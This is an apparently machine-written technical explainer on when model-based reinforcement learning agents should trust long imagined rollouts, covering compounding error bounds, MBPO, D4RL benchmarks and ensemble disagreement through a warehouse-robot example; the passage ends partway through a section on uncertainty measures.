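# When should an agent stop trusting its own long-horizon imagined rollouts?

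## What is an imagined rollout, and what does an agent use it for?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward how to act over many steps. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict its environment. A neural network takes in the current situation and a candidate action and predicts what comes next. The agent produces an imagined future, or rollout, by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

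Imagined rollouts are usually easier to get than real experience. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, mentions a robot hand that, without a learned model of this kind, needed 100 years of simulated data to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. An agent that can practise in its own predictions may need far less contact with the world. But the network has learned from limited data, and a rollout can look plausible long after it has diverged from what would really happen.

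A wheeled robot carries boxes around a warehouse, and all of its driving data come from dry floor. One corner has iced over, and the shortest way to the loading dock crosses the ice, where the robot has never driven. Can it rely on an imagined trip along that shortcut?

### The basic terms

A state $s$ describes the situation at one time step, here the robot's position, heading and speed. An action $a$ is what the agent does next, such as sending a command to the wheels. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a reward $r$, a single number. Our robot might receive −1 for every step of driving and +100 for reaching the dock. The usual simplifying assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

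The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Murphy notes that with steps of a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. The task horizon, a separate quantity, is the number of real steps over which the agent's performance counts.

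A value function $V(s)$ estimates the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy. A variant, $Q(s,a)$, fixes the first action as well. One could learn these values by driving to the end of the task many times and averaging the returns, which is slow and noisy. Temporal-difference learning makes a small correction after every step instead:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,\big]$$

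Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and the robot values its current state at 50, receives a reward of $-1$ for the step, and arrives in a state it values at 60. The target is $-1 + 0.99 \times 60 = 58.4$. This is 8.4 above the old estimate, so the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 50.84. The robot makes this update before reaching the dock, using a target that rests partly on another estimate. This is called bootstrapping. It greatly reduces the data needed, but it also lets an error in one state's value spread to the values of the states that lead there.

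### From one prediction to a rollout

A world model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. Training adjusts its parameters to make the agent's recorded transitions as probable as possible.

To produce a rollout, the agent picks a starting state and its policy chooses an action. The model predicts the next state and reward, the policy chooses an action for the predicted state, and this repeats for $k$ steps, the rollout length. From the second step onward, the model's input includes the state it just predicted, so errors in one prediction carry over into the next, which is called compounding error.

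For the first five imagined steps, the robot rolls along dry floor and the predictions are good. At step six it crosses onto the ice. The model has only dry-floor physics, so in the rollout the wheels grip and the robot turns on command. The real robot would have slid into the shelving at step seven. By step ten the imagined robot is back on dry floor on the far side, and each prediction is again accurate for a robot in that position at that speed. These predictions are useless because the real robot would not be there, so checking predictions individually can miss the problem.

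### Training on rollouts and planning with them

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods that use rollouts into four families. The first differentiates through the rollout to improve the policy directly, and the second uses rollouts to stabilize the targets in value updates like the one above. The other two, which are the main concern here, use rollouts to generate training data for a policy and to choose actions at the moment of acting.

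The first of these goes back to Dyna, an algorithm that Richard Sutton published in 1990. Dyna-style methods treat rollouts as extra experience. The best-known modern version is model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built as a loop:

1. Train the model on all real transitions so far.
2. Take an action in the real environment and store the result.
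3. Pick many states at random from that store and, from each, roll the model forward $k$ steps under the current policy.
4. Put the imagined transitions in a second store and update the policy and value function on them.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times before the model trains again. Starting from stored states matters a good deal because it lets short rollouts cover a long task. Earlier methods often began their rollouts at the start of the task, so a long task required long rollouts. Janner and colleagues instead branch off from states all along the real trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to using a structural economic model that is valid only locally. The model covers short windows around states the agent has visited, and the value function estimates the return beyond them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that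 the stored real transitions determine both where the model is accurate and where the rollouts begin. The longer a rollout runs, the further the imagined data can drift from the real data.

Model predictive control (MPC) uses the model while the agent acts. At every real step the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome over the next few steps:

$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+d}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{d} R(s_{t+h}, a_{t+h}) + V(s_{t+d+1})\Big]$$

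$R$ is the predicted reward, $d$ is the length of the plan, and $V$ stands in for the reward after the plan ends. (Murphy writes the sum without discounting.) The simplest search, random shooting, tries many random action sequences in the model and keeps the one with the highest score. The agent executes only the first action of that sequence, observes the resulting state, and plans again from there.

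MPC takes longer to choose each action because it runs a new search every time, but the same model can serve a new goal without retraining a policy. The damage from a bad rollout can also last longer in Dyna-style training than in MPC. An MPC robot that skids at the edge of the ice observes its true position one step later and can replan, if it is still in a condition to do so. A Dyna-style robot has already trained on the imagined crossing, so the false transitions have raised its value estimates for the states around the ice. Those estimates stay raised until other data lower them.

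Both uses favour the model's optimistic errors. If the model is wrong in ten places, too pessimistic in five and too optimistic in five, a search for high reward will lead to the five optimistic ones. This is called model exploitation. In the icy shortcut example, the route looks attractive because the model leaves out the skid.

### Where to stop

Cutting a rollout short does not mean ignoring what comes after. The agent adds up the predicted rewards for $k$ steps and lets the value function account for the remainder:

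$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} \hat r_{k-1} + \gamma^k V(\hat s_k)$$

The hats mark predictions. A larger $k$ puts more weight on the model and less on the value function, and either may be wrong. The robot's value function was trained on the same dry-floor data as its model, so it provides no independent information about the ice.

The question is at which imagined step, and in which region of the state space, a rollout stops being worth using. An extra step is worth using if it improves the real return the agent goes on to earn, compared with stopping one step sooner. No single cutoff works for the robot, because a rollout down a dry aisle might be useful for dozens of steps, while one that starts a metre from the ice is useful for two or three.

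### Two kinds of uncertainty

To stop at the right point, the agent needs some sign that a prediction is unreliable. Predictions can be unreliable for two distinct reasons.

Even on dry floor, dust and small bumps scatter the robot's position by about a centimetre, whatever it does. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. More data would measure the scatter better but wouldn't reduce it. The robot's uncertainty about the ice is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of data, and half an hour of driving there would remove most of it.

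Only uncertainty about the model, not noise in the process, is a sign that the model is unreliable. A good model of a noisy process should produce varied rollouts, since real outcomes vary too. Frauenknecht and colleagues use a toy problem to show how confusing the two distorts rollouts. The common way of generating rollouts adds scatter from model uncertainty to the real noise, and within a few steps the imagined trajectories spread well beyond the true ones.

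The standard tool for telling them apart is a probabilistic ensemble. In the version that Janner and colleagues use, several neural networks each learn from their own resample of the data, a set that repeats some records and omits others. Network $i$ outputs a mean and a variance for the next state and reward:

$$p^i_\theta(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu^i_\theta(s_t,a_t),\, \Sigma^i_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

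The variance $\Sigma^i$ within one network represents aleatoric uncertainty, while differences between the networks represent epistemic uncertainty. On dry floor, five networks might all predict that the robot will move one metre forward, give or take a centimetre. On ice, their predictions might range from 60 centimetres to 1.4 metres, even though each network's own margin of error is still about a centimetre. The data doesn't force the networks to either agree or disagree on ice, so how far one can rely on ensemble disagreement is largely an empirical matter. To generate a rollout, MBPO picks one of the networks at random at each step, so a single imagined trajectory combines predictions from several networks.

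### Learning without further contact

An agent with continued access to its environment has a crude way to correct false optimism, which is to act on it. The robot drives onto the ice, skids, dents some shelving, and records the skid, and the next model trains on that record. The mistake leads the agent to collect the data that corrects it.

Offline reinforcement learning removes this remedy. The agent must learn its policy from a fixed dataset collected by another policy (the behaviour policy). If it comes to believe in the shortcut, no new observation will contradict it before deployment. Methods without world models face the same difficulty. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) point out that methods which normally keep collecting data can fail without that step, and that their value estimates may diverge even when the fixed data come from an expert. Copying the recorded behaviour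 would be safer, but it gives up the chance of doing better than the behaviour policy. One way to do better is what Fu and colleagues call stitching, in which an agent uses one recorded trip from A to B and another from B to C to work out how to get from A to C.

### The standard test tasks

Most experiments in this field use a few simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg that has to hop forward without falling, Walker2d has two legs, and HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner. These problems are small compared with controlling a real robot. Each observation in the Hopper data has 11 numbers and each action has three, according to TensorFlow's catalogue entry *d4rl mujoco hopper*.

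Such an experiment involves two simulations. MuJoCo stands in for the real world, and the rollouts come from the agent's learned model, which has to approximate MuJoCo from data. Using MuJoCo lets researchers measure exactly how much reward a policy earns, which Fu and colleagues note is hard to do with datasets from real systems. It also makes the tests more predictable than a real warehouse would be, because the current state and action fully determine what happens next in MuJoCo's physics.

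D4RL is the collection of offline datasets that Fu and colleagues released for these and other tasks, typically with about a million steps in each. For the three robots the main varieties differ in who did the driving:

| Dataset | Where the data come from |
|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial parameters |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while training up to the medium level |
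| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data |

Raw returns differ widely between robots, so researchers report a normalized score. The formula, which *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses, is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average return} - \text{random policy's return}}{\text{expert policy's return} - \text{random policy's return}}$$

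A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches a particular expert policy. For HalfCheetah, the random policy's return is −280.18 and the expert's is 12,135. robomimic, a software library for robot learning, lists a return of 5,535 for an offline method called BCQ on the HalfCheetah medium data. That is 5,815 above the random return, out of a range of 12,415, which gives a score of 46.8. On Hopper's medium data, BCQ has a lower return, 2,059, but a higher score, 63.9. A policy that does worse than random scores below 0, and one that outperforms the reference expert scores above 100.

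## How fast do model errors grow, and what rollout length does theory allow?

Take a world model that is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ whenever it predicts one step from a true state. In a rollout, each step adds a fresh error of this size. The error already present in the model's input also passes through the dynamics, which stretch or shrink it by some factor $L$. If $e(t)$ is the distance between the imagined state and the real one after $t$ steps, then in the worst case

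$$e(t+1) = L\,e(t) + \varepsilon, \qquad e(0) = 0$$

Writing out the first few steps gives $\varepsilon$, then $\varepsilon(1+L)$, then $\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$. After $n$ steps the sum is

$$e(n) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \neq 1), \qquad e(n) = n\,\varepsilon \quad (L = 1)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a centimetre if the unit is a metre, the error grows like this:

| Steps | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
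|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.0995 | 0.50 | 11.6 |

After five steps the three cases are hard to tell apart, so a model that passes a short test may still be useless at 50 steps. Improving the model also extends the rollout much less when $L$ is above 1. If the agent can tolerate an error of 0.1, it can imagine ten steps with $L = 1$, and a model ten times as accurate would allow 100. With $L = 1.1$ it can imagine seven steps, and the same tenfold improvement allows only 25.

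### What the growth factor says about the system

$L$ is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can multiply the distance between two inputs. If two copies of the warehouse robot start a centimetre apart on open floor and receive the same commands, they stay a centimetre apart, and $L$ is 1. If guide rails funnel both into the same charging bay, the gap shrinks and $L$ is below 1. If two copies of a one-legged hopper are close to tipping over, a slight difference in lean grows until one has fallen and the other hasn't, so $L$ is above 1.

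Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this result that also covers random environments. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. Their bound is the same sum as above, where $L$ is the smaller of the model's constant and the environment's. A smooth model of a jumpy environment therefore gets the slower growth rate, provided its one-step error is small everywhere. The bound is tight for linear deterministic systems, so no proof could remove the exponential growth in general.

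In other systems the bound can be far too high, because $L$ is set by the worst pair of states anywhere. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a robot on a grid with obstacles. If two copies of the robot start in adjacent cells and an obstacle blocks one while the other moves away, the gap between them grows from one cell to two, so $L = 2$. Over ten steps the bound is 1,023 times the one-step error, although the gap can never exceed the size of the grid and most moves leave it unchanged.

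The policy also affects how fast errors grow. If the imagined robot and the real one each steer back towards the middle of the aisle, their paths converge even though the physics alone would not bring them together. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) includes the policy in its growth factor, but only by adding the policy's sensitivity to that of the physics, so the formula cannot account for a policy that corrects errors.

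They also calculate the factor for a simple object with a position and a velocity, where the action sets the acceleration. The factor exceeds 1 by an amount roughly proportional to the time between steps, so they conclude that frequent small steps reduce the total error. This is true for a fixed discount per step, but halving the time step doubles the number of steps per second. Two steps with a factor of 1.05 compound to $1.05^2$, or about 1.1, which is roughly the factor for a single step twice as long. An agent that has to look two seconds ahead therefore gains little.

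Errors in state turn into errors in value. If the reward changes by at most $K_R$ per unit of distance, Asadi and colleagues bound the error in a state's value by

$$\frac{\gamma\, K_R\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K_R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is about 9 for $L = 0.9$ and 99 for $L = 1$. For $L = 1.1$, $\gamma L$ is above 1, so the errors grow faster than the discount shrinks them and there is no finite bound.

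All of this assumes that $\varepsilon$ is the same everywhere, but the warehouse robot's one-step error might be a centimetre on dry floor and half a metre on ice. The 2019 paper *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* tries to address this by setting the planning horizon separately for each state, based on a learned estimate of the accumulated error nearby.

### Why a search makes the errors worse

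The analysis so far has assumed that the agent's actions don't depend on the model's errors. Model exploitation breaks that assumption, and in a simple case we can calculate the size of the effect.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would all earn the same real return, and each forecast equals that return plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecast for a randomly chosen plan would be right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest forecast, which is the one with the largest error. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates the expected largest of $n$ such errors as $(0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$. This is 3.24 for 1,000 plans and rises slowly with $n$, from about 1.5 for ten plans to 4.9 for a million.

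*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This expected shortfall is large when the options are equally good. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper's figures confirms that it shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the option with the highest estimate then tends to be the best one.

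Longer plans make the problem worse because the agent is choosing among forecasts that contain more error. If every step adds an independent error of standard deviation 1 to the forecast return, the total error over 50 steps has a standard deviation of about 7, and the best of 1,000 such plans overstates its return by about 23. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) splits this kind of overstatement into a nonnegative contribution from each step. In this example, the first step contributes 3.24 and the second 1.34. The contributions shrink because the leading plan's margin grows, so new errors change the ranking less often.

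A learned model's errors are correlated across plans. Every route over the ice shares the same mistake about grip, so 1,000 plans may contain only a handful of distinct errors. That weakens the effect of comparing many plans, but the errors are also unlikely to follow a normal curve, and one large error is enough to mislead a search. Suppose the model forecasts 999 routes correctly and overvalues the icy one by 20, which makes it look the best. A random choice would pick the icy route once in 1,000 times, for an average overstatement of 0.02, while a search for the highest forecast would pick it every time and overstate by 20. Training a policy on rollouts is also a search, but it uses gradient steps instead of a list of plans.

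### From wrong predictions to lost reward

Janner and colleagues bound how much worse a policy can do in reality than in the model. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The model error $\varepsilon_m$ is the average distance between predicted and true transitions, on states and actions from the policy that collected the data, at the time step where that average is largest. The policy shift $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the distance between that old policy and the current one in the state where they differ most. A shift of 0.1 means, roughly, that the new policy acts differently up to one time in ten.

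Write $\eta[\pi]$ for the policy's real return and $\hat\eta[\pi]$ for its return in the model, with rollouts that run to the end of the task. Then

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

An agent that raises its return in the model by more than the bracketed penalty is guaranteed to improve its real return, but the penalty can be too large for this guarantee to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, a model error of 0.01 and no policy shift, the penalty is $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 / 0.0001 = 198$, while the largest possible return is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Even for a policy with a perfect score in the model, the bound guarantees only a real return of at least −98, which is uninformative because returns in this environment can't be negative.

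Some of this is slack in the proof. The classic result of this kind, the simulation lemma, gives 99 for the same numbers. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced much of the remaining slack to the way the standard argument adds up errors. It charges another 0.01 of misplaced probability at every step, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all the probability there is, and it goes on charging. Lobel and Parr track the overlap between the real and imagined distributions instead. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so after 200 steps at least 13% is left. Their bound, with $\varepsilon_R$ for the reward error and $\varepsilon_T$ for twice the total variation error, is

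$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

This gives 49.7 here, and it can never exceed the largest possible return.

The bound is also the tightest possible in terms of these quantities, as Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example. In warehouse terms, the model predicts that the robot will keep rolling and collect a reward of 1 at every step, but the real robot has a 1% chance per step of getting stuck for good and earning nothing. The model's return is 100 and the real one is about 50.3. An error of 0.01 per step can therefore make the real return over a long task about half the predicted one, and any better guarantee needs further assumptions about where the errors occur or what effects they have.

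### Rollouts that branch from real states

One way out is to ask less of the model. Janner and colleagues analysed rollouts that start from states the old policy really visited and run for only $k$ steps under the new one. Let $\eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi]$ be the return under this mixed scheme. Their initial bound, after combining terms, is

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi) + 2\varepsilon_\pi\right]$$

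The $\gamma^k$ term is the penalty for stale data. The starting states come from the old policy, and a longer rollout gives the new policy more steps to make up for that. The term with $k$ in front is the penalty for using the model. Lengthening the rollout from $k$ to $k+1$ steps lowers the stale-data term by $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi$ and raises the model term by $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$. Since $\gamma^k$ is never more than 1, the increase is always larger than the decrease. The total penalty is therefore smallest at $k = 0$, which means not using the model at all.

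The $2\varepsilon_\pi$ term causes the problem. The model has been checked only on the old policy's data, and the proof assumes that its error rises by two units for every unit of policy shift. Janner and colleagues tested how error grows in practice by training a model on data from a fixed policy, then improving the policy without retraining the model and measuring the model's error on each new policy. The error rose as the policies moved further apart, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

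So they replaced the assumption with a direct quantity, $\varepsilon_{m'}$, the model's error under the current policy:

$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \eta^{\text{branch}}[\pi] - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + k\,\varepsilon_{m'}\right]$$

Now an extra step still saves $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi$ but costs only $\varepsilon_{m'}$. The first imagined step pays off if $\varepsilon_{m'} < \varepsilon_\pi$, in other words if the model is less wrong than the data are stale. Later steps pay off until $\gamma^k$ has shrunk the saving below the cost. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a policy shift of 0.1:

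| Model error under the current policy | Best rollout length | Penalty at that length | Penalty at length 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 or more | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.08 | 23 | 1,955 | 2,000 |
| 0.05 | 69 | 1,690 | 2,000 |

The best rollout length is very sensitive to a number that the agent knows only roughly. Estimating 0.05 when the true value is 0.08 triples the length. The penalty columns show a more serious problem. They assume a maximum reward of 1, and the largest possible return is 100, so a penalty of 1,690 guarantees nothing, and there is little reason to trust a length chosen to minimise it. Even at length 0, the penalty stays above 100 unless the policy shift is below 0.005.

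Fan and Ramadge found a deeper problem with the bounds, which use total variation distance. Janner and colleagues ran their experiments in MuJoCo, where the physics is deterministic, so the true next state is a single point. If the model predicts any other point, however close, the two distributions don't overlap and the distance is 1. The distance is also 1 if the model predicts a smooth bell curve around the right answer, because the curve assigns zero probability to any single point. With $\varepsilon_{m'} = 1$, the best length in the second bound is 0 again, since a policy shift can't exceed 1. The theorem therefore doesn't justify using the model on the tasks that made the method well known.

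Fan and Ramadge derived bounds for deterministic systems using the Wasserstein distance, which counts a near miss as a small error. They apply a second, smaller discount factor $\beta$ to the imagined part instead of fixing its length, which is equivalent to an average rollout of $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. This restores a finite bound in some systems where errors grow. For example, with $L = 1.1$ and the task's own discount of 0.99, the product of the two is 1.089, so errors grow faster than the discount shrinks them. Using $\beta = 0.9$ lowers the product to 0.99, which makes the bound finite.

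In Fan and Ramadge's analysis, the error always increases with rollout length, but the shortest length is useless because at $\beta = 0$ the policy learns to maximise only immediate reward. In a typical MuJoCo task, where the reward is speed minus a penalty for effort, such a policy does nothing. An error bound alone can't determine the best length because it leaves out what the agent gains by looking further ahead, which Fan and Ramadge treat as mathematically intractable. They based their suggested value, $\beta \approx 0.9$ or about ten steps, on the settings that Janner and colleagues had already found to work.

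### MBPO and its experiments

MBPO uses the branched rollouts from this analysis but not its formula for their length. For every real step, it generates 400 rollouts from an ensemble of seven networks and makes 20 to 40 policy updates. It makes these updates with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used model-free method, one that learns from real transitions without a world model.

The rollout length follows a schedule set by hand for each task. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d it is 1 throughout. On Hopper it stays at 1 for the first 20,000 real steps, then rises linearly to 15 at step 100,000. For the most complex robot, a simulated humanoid, it rises to 25 over 300,000 steps. The reasoning is that more data improve the model, and a better model can support longer rollouts. But the schedule depends only on the step count, so the Hopper agent would imagine 15 steps at step 100,000 even if its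 model were poor.

In 2019, MBPO performed as well on Ant, a four-legged robot, after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, it needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience. To test whether the model caused the speedup, Janner and colleagues gave SAC the same large number of updates per real step but no imagined data, and SAC learned only slightly faster.

They also varied the rollout length on Hopper. The schedule from 1 to 15 steps did best, but a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. With 200-step rollouts the agent still learned, but less well than with short ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too poor for effective learning. When they used the model to improve value targets instead of generating training data, a single imagined step was again surprisingly competitive. A later reimplementation in *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil,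 2024) fixed the length at 1 on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the suite that includes Hopper and Walker2d, and matched the original's data efficiency. On these tasks, most of the gain came from using the model at all, and tuning the rollout length added less.

Janner and colleagues tested whether a policy trained this way exploits the model, as the argument about searching suggests it should, by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in MuJoCo. The two were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. They credit the short rollouts, which leave a policy less room to profit from model errors. MBPO also keeps collecting real data, which correct false optimism, so the result is weak evidence about offline learning.

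Underestimation can also do harm, however. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO with single-step rollouts on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks broadly similar to those in Gym. On six of them, MBPO never improved on a random policy, while SAC without the model learned steadily. Errors could not compound over a single step, so the individual predictions were bad enough to cause the failures. On the Gym tasks, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size of the quantity it was predicting, but it stayed above 25% on all six failing tasks and was over 100% on the hopper tasks. After trying a range of known remedies, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental.

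A year later, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) found the cause and in effect withdrew that verdict in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*. MBPO's networks predict the next state and the reward together, and when the numbers for the state are much larger, training neglects the reward. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the model predicted rewards close to zero for states that actually earned much more. Most of the training data were imagined, so these false rewards outnumbered the true ones, and the agent learned to expect little reward from any action. The networks also predicted the change in state rather than the next state itself, which made their predictions far more uncertain on this task.

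The fix was to rescale each target separately and predict the next state directly. On the humanoid task, neither change was enough alone. With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where MBPO had previously failed, and it kept its strong results on Gym. Neither the failure nor the fix involved rollout length. No stopping rule helps when the first imagined step is already misleading, and this problem can't be detected from a bound that takes $\varepsilon$ as given.

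### A shorter planning horizon is a different remedy

An older result resembles the argument for short rollouts. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by giving future rewards less weight when it plans. The agent computes its policy with a guidance discount $\gamma$ that is smaller than the evaluation discount $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, which is used to measure its performance.

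Their explanation is overfitting. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so barring ties, a single policy is optimal whatever the transitions are. As $\gamma$ rises, the number of candidate policies, meaning those that would be optimal under some set of transitions, can grow but never shrink. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 policies, and under mild conditions at least 256 of them are candidates when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. A small dataset can make any of these candidates look best by luck. This is the best-of-1,000 problem again, and a shorter horizon helps by reducing the number of candidates.

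For a model estimated from $n$ samples of every state and action, Jiang and colleagues bound the loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ counts the candidate policies. The left-hand term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term is the loss from overfitting, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data. Like the bounds on rollouts, this one is more useful for explaining which way to adjust the horizon than for setting its length. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the short-sightedness term alone is 90 out of a possible 100.

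The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, gave the agent between 5 and 50 short trajectories of data, and tried a range of guidance discounts. The true discount was 0.99, but the best guidance discount averaged less than about 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of about three steps instead of 100. The best discount rose as the agent got more data. They also chose the discount from the data alone by fitting one model to part of the data, computing a policy for each discount, and scoring those policies in a second model fitted to the rest. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed discount at every dataset size.

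In those random problems, the agent solved the estimated models exactly instead of using rollouts, so errors could not compound along a chain of predictions. The models were wrong because data were scarce, and the remedy was to give less weight to distant rewards.

Cutting a rollout short doesn't change that weight, because the value function covers the remaining steps. Suppose the loading dock, worth +100, is 30 steps away. For an agent that plans with a discount of 0.65, the dock is worth about 0.0002 now, so the agent might as well ignore it. For one that imagines five steps and keeps a discount of 0.99, the dock is still worth about 74, but the agent relies on the value function for 25 of the 30 steps. Evidence that an agent with a poor model should use a low discount therefore doesn't show that it should use short rollouts. An agent could reasonably use only a low discount if it has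 more reason to doubt its choice among policies, or only short rollouts if it has more reason to doubt its chain of predictions.

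## Does disagreement between models reveal that a prediction is wrong?

The error bounds treat the size of the model's error as known, but an agent can't measure it during a rollout because it has no true next state to compare with its prediction. The usual substitute is ensemble disagreement, and how well it works depends on why trained networks differ.

### Why networks agree near data and diverge away from it

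Training pushes every network in an ensemble towards the recorded outcomes. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the idea behind the method is that members converge to the same predictions where there are data and differ elsewhere. Away from the data, a network's output depends on things that vary between members, such as its random starting weights, the order in which it received the data, and the records in its resample.

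A linear model makes this exact. Suppose the warehouse robot has a frost sensor, which read zero on every recorded trip, and each member predicts the distance travelled in the next step as

$$\hat d = w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{frost}$$

Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its input, so all members learn the same $w_1$, while $w_2$ stays at its random starting value. On dry floor the frost reading is zero, so $w_2$ has no effect and the members agree. On ice, each member multiplies the reading by its own random $w_2$, so their predictions differ.

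*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives the general formula for linear models. The variance of the members' predictions at an input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P x \rVert^2$$

Here $Px$ is the part of $x$ that points in directions the data never covered, and $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights. Disagreement is useful because $Px$ is zero for familiar inputs and grows for unfamiliar ones. But doubling $\alpha$ also doubles the spread on ice, even though the robot has the same data and knows no less about ice. So even in this ideal case, disagreement can rank inputs by how unfamiliar they are, but its size depends on a training setting.

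Disagreement is even harder to interpret in large neural networks. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied ensembles of simplified networks that have more parameters than data points and train only their last layer. They proved that the variance between members measures how much a prediction would be expected to change if the network were made infinitely wide. This change may well be larger where data are scarce, but it isn't the same as uncertainty from lack of data.

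### Four ways to measure it

Suppose $N$ members each predict a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for a single number, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the means. Four measures are common:

| Measure | Formula | Uncertainty it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the means | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2}$ | epistemic |
| Largest pairwise difference | $\max_{i,j} \lvert \mu_i - \mu_j \rvert$ | epistemic |
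| Total ensemble variance | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$ | both |
| Largest predicted variance | $\max_i \sigma_i^2$ | aleatoric |

For a whole state, the same formulas use distances between vectors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) squares the first measure to estimate uncertainty. Many authors also report the square root of the total variance, which has the same units as the prediction.

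Suppose five ensemble members each predict how many metres the robot will move, with a predicted standard deviation of 0.01 metres. The robot may be on dry floor, on ice in the corner where it has never driven, or in an aisle that froze last night after the robot had crossed it a thousand times.

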